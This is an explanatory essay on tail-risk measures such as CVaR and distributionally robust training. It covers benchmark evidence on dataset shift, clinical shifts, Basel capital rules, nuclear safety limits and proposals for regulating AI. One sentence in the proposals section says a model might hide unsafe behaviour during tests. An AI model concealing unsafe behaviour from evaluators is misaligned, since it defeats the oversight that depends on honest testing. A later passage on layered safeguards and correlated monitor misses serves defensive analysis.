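Suppose a diagnostic model moves from a hospital where 75% of patients are under 65 to one where 25% are. Its error rate rises from 10% to 14% on younger patients and from 20% to 30% on older ones. The overall error rate rises from 12.5% to 26%, or by 13.5 points. This rise can be divided using a shared population, here half young and half old. At the old error rates, the model's overall error rate on this population is 15%, which is 2.5 points higher than at the first hospital. At the new error rates, it is 22%, a further rise of 7 points. The new hospital's mix of patients adds the last 4 points. The changed relation between inputs and outcomes therefore accounts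 for 7 of the 13.5 points, or 52%, and the changed inputs account for the other 6.5.

The split depends on the choice of shared population. The changed relation would account for 5.5 points (41%) if we compared the error rates on the old hospital's patients, and 8.5 points (63%) if we compared them on the new hospital's patients. Cai and colleagues found that the choice seldom altered their qualitative conclusions, but we should treat a figure close to half with some caution.

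Nobody knows the densities for real data, so Liu and colleagues train a classifier to predict which population a record came from and convert its predictions into weights.

### From California to Puerto Rico

One example is a model trained on 20,000 Californians to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. A change in how the other information in the records relates to income accounted for 89% of this 10.3-point drop. In these data, 41% of Californians earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of Puerto Ricans, so answering "no" for every Puerto Rican would have been right 89% of the time.

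Liu and colleagues looked for where the relation had changed most by fitting one model to each population and finding the people for whom the two models' predictions differed. These were mostly college graduates in business, finance, law and education. Such jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so they added a variable from the census for English proficiency. This reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference when the Californian model was used in South Dakota.

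Liu and colleagues studied census, taxi and traffic-accident data, using 20 natural combinations of task and training population and testing each on several other places or years. Their counts add up to 348 cases in which accuracy fell by more than five points. A change in the relation between inputs and outcome accounted for most of the fall in 280 of these cases (80%). In the seven combinations they examined most closely, it accounted for most of the fall in 87% of the cases where accuracy dropped by more than eight points. They suggest that tables often lack variables that affect the outcome, whereas a photograph usually contains nearly everything a person needs to label it.

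However, the changed inputs mattered more in all four comparisons between years, and in 35 of the 49 cases in which an accident model trained on California, Florida or Minnesota lost more than five points in another state.

### How the robust methods fared

Liu and colleagues used 22 methods, with up to 200 settings each, to train more than 86,000 models. The robust methods included CVaR, a $\chi^2$ ball, group DRO and the DORO methods, which discard outliers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six natural shifts. XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The last two columns compare neural networks trained on average loss and on CVaR.

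| Shift | Drop due to changed relation | XGBoost, old data | XGBoost, new data | Average-loss network, new data | CVaR network, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 81.4 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 82% | 80.0 | 71.2 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Taxi times, New York to Bogotá | 100% | 86.5 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 62% | 85.8 | 70.1 | 66.4 | 61.7 |
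| Accidents, California to Oregon | 60% | 86.6 | 65.4 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 79.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 67.5 |

CVaR helped in three cases, hurt in two and made no difference in one. On average it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Even the success in Hawaii is doubtful. All five robust methods scored between 78.3% and 78.6% there, and one had the same score in every run, as would happen if they predicted the same outcome for nearly everyone.

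On average across the places tested, DRO did no better than ordinary training of the same kind of network. It also had no consistent advantage in the place where each model did worst, where a worst-case method should be strongest.

Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on more data from the old population. This put DRO at a disadvantage, because accuracy on such data doesn't measure protection against a shift. When they used data from the new population instead, both the DRO methods and the tree methods improved notably. In a 2025 revision with 45 methods and eight datasets, they again found the robust methods no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its tuning mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

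The type of model also affected performance on groups within a population. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets and found that tree-based models did well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness. This may be partly because trees suit tabular data. Trees are hard to combine with DRO, so Liu and colleagues applied DRO only to neural networks. Any gap between XGBoost and a CVaR network therefore combines the effects of the objective and the model.

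### Shifts in clinical systems

Liu and colleagues had no medical data, but *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* includes healthcare among its 15 prediction tasks, each of which has a shift. Koh and colleagues review earlier evidence from medicine. Nestor and colleagues found that a hospital's switch between electronic record systems made predictions less accurate. The COVID-19 epidemic changed the mix of chest X-rays. Hospitals differ in imaging and in how they run laboratory tests, and clinical procedures and the definitions of diagnoses change over time.

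Tail-risk objectives reweight existing data, so they suit some of these changes better than others. Reweighting can account for a higher proportion of X-rays showing a known kind of pneumonia, but not for X-rays of a new disease or a record system that stores a blood result in a different field. It can account for a broader definition of a disease only if the old data include some patients with the diagnosis who resemble those the new definition adds.

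Disparities between patients are not always due to a shift. Koh and colleagues cite several studies in which the accuracy of medical models differed fairly little between demographic groups, even where the groups' health differed widely. Unequal access to care, for example, can make one group sicker without making the model less accurate for it.

Konti and colleagues, who grouped patients by the tests doctors had ordered, offer more encouraging evidence. Their method uses the training patients to estimate the lowest loss achievable for each group. It sets aside part of a group, uses the remaining patients to choose and train the best of several candidate models, and measures that model's loss on the part set aside. It repeats this for each part and averages the results. Choosing and scoring a model on the same patients would make the estimate too optimistic. The method then lowers the estimate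 by a margin that is larger for small groups, because an estimate that is too high would understate how much a group's loss could be reduced.

On three medical datasets, the method reduced the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods. The objective alone does not explain this reduction, because the method also trains a single model in which data from one group can improve predictions for another, even when the two have no tests in common. It did best when groups differed in how predictable their outcomes were, or when they were too small to train a good separate model on.

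Low loss in every group does not protect a hospital if the kinds of patients in each group change. Suppose doctors order a scan only for the sickest third of patients, and then the scanner breaks. Everyone is now in the group without a scan, including the sickest third.

### Fitting the set to past shifts

The CVaR set can include populations in which the relation changes, but it also includes many that will never exist, and training has to guard against the worst of them. Liu and colleagues blame this for DRO's poor average results and suspect that its worst cases rarely occur in practice.

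Their figures can be used to check roughly how large the set needs to be. If each error counts as a loss of 1, CVaR is the error rate divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. XGBoost's error rate on accidents was 13.4% in California and 34.6% in Oregon, so CVaR on the Californian data would have equalled the Oregon error rate at $\alpha$ = 13.4/34.6, or 39%. For the other five shifts in the table, the same calculation gives an $\alpha$ between 47% and 74%. A bound at $\alpha$ = 39% would have held in all six cases. At $\alpha$ = 10%, the bound would have been an error rate of 100%, which is useless because it holds for any model.

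This suggests that the tail fractions of 1% to 10% common in the literature are far too cautious for average error after shifts of this kind. It does not show that training at $\alpha$ = 39% would produce a better model, or that Oregon's accidents belong to the set. With 47 variables, some combinations in Oregon may never have occurred in California, even though the bound on the error happened to hold.

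An engineer could use past shifts in the same way to choose $\alpha$ for a new system. If the next shift is as likely as any earlier one to be the worst, the chance that it exceeds all $k$ earlier ones is $1/(k+1)$. This is 14% with six past shifts and 5% with 19. A hospital that has changed its record system only twice therefore has very little evidence for choosing $\alpha$. The assumption also fails if the next shift is of a new kind. Nor are these six shifts a random sample, because Liu and colleagues picked them to represent a range of shifts.

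Past shifts may be more useful for deciding which parts of the distribution to let vary. If records from several hospitals show that test ordering differs widely but patients' ages do not, the engineer can hold age fixed, as Subbaswamy and colleagues' method allows. They also suggest using the worst subpopulation the method finds to warn hospitals where not to trust a model that is already trained.

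To choose between models for the wildlife photographs, Koh and colleagues tuned each method on images from cameras in neither the training set nor the test set. This worked at least as well as tuning on images from cameras in the training set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite on other datasets, perhaps because those had only a few, very different domains.

Data from the new population are even more useful. In the Puerto Rican example, Liu and colleagues added 250 local records to the 20,000 Californian ones. Accuracy improved more when the local records came from the graduates for whom the relation had changed most than when they came from the whole population. A hospital could similarly check a few hundred of its own cases before relying on a model from elsewhere, provided it can wait for the outcomes.

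### Harms that the benchmarks cannot measure

These studies mostly measure accuracy, which counts harmless and fatal mistakes equally. They therefore test whether robust training maintains average performance after a shift, but barely test whether it prevents disasters. Suppose one prediction in 10,000 leads to a death. A test set of 20,000 records, the usual size in Liu and colleagues' study, would contain two such cases on average, and none 14% of the time. If a shift made these deaths ten times as common, accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

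The records also cover only shifts that somebody noticed and measured. Researchers need outcomes from after the shift, which a hospital may not supply if it withdraws a failing model or never checks it. Privacy laws keep many other medical records out of public datasets.

All the comparisons in this section use data that others had already collected. None of these studies deployed a CVaR-trained model and tracked what happened to the people it affected. A field trial could randomly assign hospitals to a model trained on CVaR or one trained on average loss, and count serious harms. If CVaR training halved a harm that occurs once in 10,000 patients, the trial would need about 470,000 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. To test protection against shifts, the trial would also have to run long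 enough for a shift to occur.

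## Tail-risk measures in regulation and in proposals for AI

Banking shows what can happen when an authority requires a tail measure. Supervisors require banks to fund part of their trading with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses without failing. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on a minimum, which its members write into their own countries' rules.

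### From VaR to expected shortfall

The Committee's first standard for trading losses, in January 1996, let banks calculate their capital requirements with their own VaR models. The financial crisis of 2007–09 showed that these requirements were too low. In July 2009 the Committee added a second VaR, based on a period of market stress, and in May 2012 it proposed replacing both with expected shortfall, the usual name for CVaR in banking. The Committee announced the final standard in January 2016 (Basel Committee, 2016). The start date moved from 2019 to 2022, and then to 2023.

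VaR at $\alpha$ = 1% does not capture losses with a probability below 1%. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) blames this for "perverse incentives" to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions but had large tail risks. Suppose a trading desk insures others against a market crash and has a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million, with no loss otherwise. Its VaR at 1% is zero, so it needs no capital under a VaR-based requirement. Its CVaR at 2.5% is 0.005 × $100 million / 0.025 = $20 million.

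The Basel Committee set $\alpha$ = 2.5% in the new standard because CVaR at that level captures about as much risk as VaR did at 1% (*Fundamental review of the trading book*, 2013). It therefore chose $\alpha$ for continuity with the old rule and did not derive it from how much loss society should tolerate. For normally distributed losses, CVaR at 2.5% is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 1% is 2.33. The gap is wider when the tail is heavier. If $P(L > x) = 1/x^2$, CVaR at 2.5% is 12.6 and VaR at 1% is 10.

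### Margins around the number

The Committee does not rely on CVaR alone. Under the current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank has to calculate it for the worst 12 months for its portfolio in a record that goes back at least to 2007. Many prices lack such a long record, so the bank uses a reduced set of prices for the stressed period and scales up the result:

$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathrm{ES}_{\text{reduced, stress}} \times \max\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{ES}_{\text{full, now}}}{\mathrm{ES}_{\text{reduced, now}}},\; 1\right)$$

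If the reduced set gives 60 under stress and 20 now, and the full set gives 25 now, the result is 60 × 25/20 = 75. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% contains about six observations. Banks may use overlapping ten-day price changes, so all six could come from one bad fortnight.

The rules also give banks only half the benefit of diversification. A bank calculates CVaR for its whole portfolio and separately for each class of risk, such as interest rates or share prices, then averages the portfolio figure with the sum of the separate figures. The three-component machine described earlier had a CVaR of 9, and its components' CVaRs added up to 12.75, so this rule would give 10.875. The Committee's reason is that diversification benefits estimated from past data disappeared in the crisis.

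A bank cannot include a risk in its CVaR model if the risk has too few observed prices. It must instead hold capital against a stress scenario, or against the maximum possible loss if its supervisor accepts none of its scenarios.

Banks can avoid most of this by using a standardised approach, in which the Committee sets the risk weights. BMO and UBS did so, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026); FRTB is the Committee's name for the reform. Temporary relief granted in June 2026 did little to encourage the use of internal models in Europe, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expected a further reform to increase their use only slightly. The US version was still a proposal without a deadline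 in May, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026). Ten years after the standard appeared, there is therefore little experience of banks running on their own CVaR models.

### Why supervisors still check VaR

Supervisors backtest a bank's model by comparing its forecasts with what happened. Although CVaR determines the capital, the backtest in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* uses one-day VaR at $\alpha$ = 1%. A day counts as an exception if the loss exceeds the forecast, and an accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 days. The table shows the consequences of each result and its probability for an accurate model and for one with twice the expected rate of exceptions.

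| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier on capital | Chance if accurate | Chance if exceeded on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | Under 0.1% | 3% |

The test thus misses a seriously flawed model almost half the time, even though the events it counts happen every few months. It also treats a loss slightly above the forecast the same as a ruinous one.

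Regulators probably kept VaR because it is easy to check, since each day's loss either exceeds it or does not. To check CVaR at $\alpha$ = 2.5%, supervisors would have to judge the size of about six large losses a year. According to BIS guidance, the test uses one-day forecasts because banks' portfolios change too much over longer periods to compare forecasts with results meaningfully. One compromise, in *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016), is to test VaR at several levels at once. This roughly checks CVaR, which is the average of VaR over all levels up to $\alpha$. Basel's test for individual trading desks already uses two levels, 1% and 2.5%.

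### Elicitability

Ranking two forecasters requires a score, such as the squared error for forecasts of the mean. A measure is elicitable if some score has its lowest expected value when the forecast equals the true value of the measure. VaR is elicitable. A suitable score is the absolute difference between the loss and the forecast, multiplied by $1-\alpha$ if the loss is higher than the forecast and by $\alpha$ if it is lower. The forecast with the lowest expected score is VaR.

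CVaR has no such score, as an example shows. At $\alpha$ = 10%, a loss that is always 1 has a CVaR of 1, and so does a loss that is 2 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. If a suitable score existed, a forecast of 1 would have the lowest expected score for both losses. It would also have the lowest expected score if a coin toss decided which loss applied, because the expected score would then be the average of the two. But the worst 10% of cases in this mixture consists of 2.5 percentage points with a loss of 2 and 7.5 with a loss of 1, so its CVaR is 1.25, not 1.

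This led some people to doubt that anyone could backtest CVaR. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, answered that elicitability matters for ranking models and is irrelevant to a pass-or-fail test. They also pointed out that a score does exist for forecasts of VaR and CVaR together. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, describe a family of these scores. One member, for a VaR forecast $v$ and a positive CVaR forecast $c$, is

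$$S(v, c; L) = \frac{1}{c}\Big(v + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(L - v,\, 0)\Big) + \log c$$

The expected value of the large bracket is the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Its minimum is the CVaR, reached when $v$ is the VaR. With $v$ at that value, the whole score is lowest when $c$ equals the CVaR.

For model B at $\alpha$ = 10%, the correct forecast, a VaR of 0.5 and a CVaR of 4.25, has an expected score of 2.45, where lower is better. A forecaster with the correct VaR but a CVaR of 3.5 scores 2.47, and so ranks above one with the correct CVaR but a VaR of 3, who scores 2.74. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) objects that a joint score therefore cannot show whose CVaR forecast is more accurate.

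Joint scores still allow a supervisor to reverse the burden of proof. In an ordinary backtest, a bank passes unless the data show its model to be wrong. Fissler and colleagues suggest that it should pass only if the data show its model to be better than a standard one, much as a drug company must show that a new medicine works. In their simulation, one model used each day's expected return and a cruder one used only the long-run distribution. With 250 days of data, the comparison showed the first model to be superior 87% of the time. Ordinary backtests accepted the cruder model too, because its forecasts were right on average. An AI regulator could compare a developer's estimate of tail losses with a standard estimate in the same way, if enough losses occur to test them.

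### Nuclear plants and layers of protection

Reactor accidents are too rare for any of these tests, so engineers calculate their frequency from the failure rates of parts. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and its last-resort cooling fails one time in 50. If the failures are independent, the core overheats about once in a million years. But if a flood disables all three once in 10,000 years, the true frequency is about a hundred times higher. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

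Regulators require defence in depth, meaning several different layers of protection, so that safety does not depend on one layer or one calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats the added risk from a plant modification as very small if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year. The limit for large early releases of radioactive material is ten times stricter. Even then, the owner must preserve defence in depth and safety margins, comply with the other regulations, and monitor the effects of the change.

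Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, writes that nuclear regulators do not judge safety by expected outcomes. This is true of the decision as a whole, but the numerical part of the US guide compares mean estimates with two limits. These limits work more like VaR than CVaR because each restricts how often an event happens. The guide accounts for severity by setting a stricter limit on the worse event.

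### What AI rules ask for

The EU's AI Act does not require CVaR or any other particular tail statistic. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose, then test the system against them. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical limit. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks.

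The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also lets developers set the numbers. Signatories define their own levels of systemic risk and their own criteria for accepting it, with a safety margin. They may estimate probability and severity in words such as "unlikely" and "high".

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, but it does not set a maximum probability for such an incident.

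### Proposals to go further

Navaie argued in July 2026 that evidence about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's aims and behaviour stay compatible with human values, should bound the worst outcomes rather than report averages. Navaie also argued that the more severe and irreversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence should be. In a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited independent verification of its main claim. One person classified the papers, so the figures are rough.

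Navaie nevertheless rejects a numerical target. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they have accident records, well-defined failure modes, and conditions that change slowly. Alignment researchers have none of these, and a model might also hide unsafe behaviour during tests.

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) draw on operations research, the mathematical study of running complex systems such as supply chains. They argue that the more an AI agent may do without approval, the more explicit its constraints should be. They recommend that developers test the agent's decisions against the worst distribution in an uncertainty set. Developers should also tie each safety requirement to a measurable signal, an action agreed in advance, and a named person who takes over. For example, a hospital scheduling agent might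 hand control to a duty manager once predicted waiting times pass a limit. The paper is a design proposal and offers no evidence that such systems have fewer accidents.

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, comes closest to a numerical standard. Developers would simulate a policy many times in varied conditions, and could use it only if

$$\hat p_{\text{violation}} \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha \le \kappa$$

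They would then choose the admissible policy with the highest expected utility. Institutions would set the limits $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$, and Duffey acknowledges that this involves value judgements. Unlike most methods in the earlier sections, this one does not change training and only controls what the system may do.

Duffey's formula for CVaR is the shortcut that fails when losses tie. At $\alpha$ = 10%, model B would pass a limit of 1 even though its CVaR is 4.25, so a regulator who adopted the rule would need to correct the formula. The simulator matters even more, because a disaster it never generates adds nothing to either estimate.

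### Who sets α, and for what unit

In banking, the Committee fixes $\alpha$, and supervisors or banks may apply stricter standards. An AI developer free to choose $\alpha$ would have a reason to pick a large value, because model B has a better CVaR than model A whenever $\alpha$ is above 75%. An authority should therefore probably set $\alpha$. Starting from the reweighting theorem, the authority could estimate how much more common a hazard might become. If the hazard might become twenty times more common, $\alpha$ should be at most 5%.

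The authority also has to specify what counts as one case. Suppose a chatbot gives a million responses a day, and one in a million causes a loss of 20. The CVaR per response at $\alpha$ = 1% is 0.002. If the failures are independent, the worst 1% of days average about 4.4 failures, so the CVaR of a day's total loss is about 89. Under a limit of 1, the authority would approve the chatbot if a case is one response but ban it if a case is one day.

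### Harms without a common unit

Banks measure every loss in money. An AI system might cause deaths, fraud and breaches of privacy, and calculating CVaR requires a single number for each outcome. Dividing SB 53's damage threshold by its casualty threshold gives $20 million per death or serious injury, but legislators presumably did not intend this as an exchange rate. Duffey would simulate outcomes under a range of possible values. This makes the disagreement visible, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each view.

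A regulator can avoid the problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, as the nuclear guide does for core damage and releases. If ten kinds of harm may each occur in at most one case in 10,000, then at most one case in 1,000 involves any of them. The regulator still has to decide how strict each limit should be, which implies some comparison between harms, but does not have to defend a price for a life.

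### Failures too rare to sample

If a system fails at a rate $u$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is about $e^{-un}$. This drops below 5% when $un$ is above 3, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Showing that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying. The trials must also resemble actual use, which no developer can ensure when people are looking for new ways to misuse a model.

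Developers could follow nuclear engineers and estimate the failure rates of separate safeguards. Suppose a model answers 1% of dangerous requests, a filter misses 1% of harmful answers, and a monitor misses 1% of what gets past the filter. Then one dangerous request in a million leads to harm. But if a tenth of the requests that get past the model also get past the other two, perhaps because all three were trained on similar data, one in 1,000 leads to harm. Developers can test for this overlap by running the requests that get past one safeguard against the others.

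### Whether to have a numerical standard

A tail-risk measure defined by an authority would let people compare systems, and would stop developers from choosing whichever measure makes their own system look best. It would also account for how severe errors are. Under the EU's current rules, a developer could meet an error-rate threshold with a system whose rare errors are lethal.

Banking also shows how such a number can mislead. The Committee found large differences between banks' own calculations of the capital they needed, and before the crisis banks could move assets to whichever part of their accounts required less capital. AI developers might similarly classify a serious incident as misuse and leave it out of the tail. And a bank's CVaR determines the size of a buffer that covers losses after they happen. Capital or insurance could compensate victims of fraud involving an AI system,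 but neither could reverse a death, so a CVaR limit for AI would also have to prevent harm.

The case for a numerical standard is strongest where failures are common enough to count and the harm they cause is fairly clear, as with errors in medical triage or collisions involving driverless cars. For catastrophes that nobody has observed, a CVaR figure would mostly reflect the assumptions in the simulator. Regulators could treat these catastrophes as the Basel Committee treats risks without enough price data, by excluding them from the model and requiring the developer to plan for a severe scenario that the regulator has approved.
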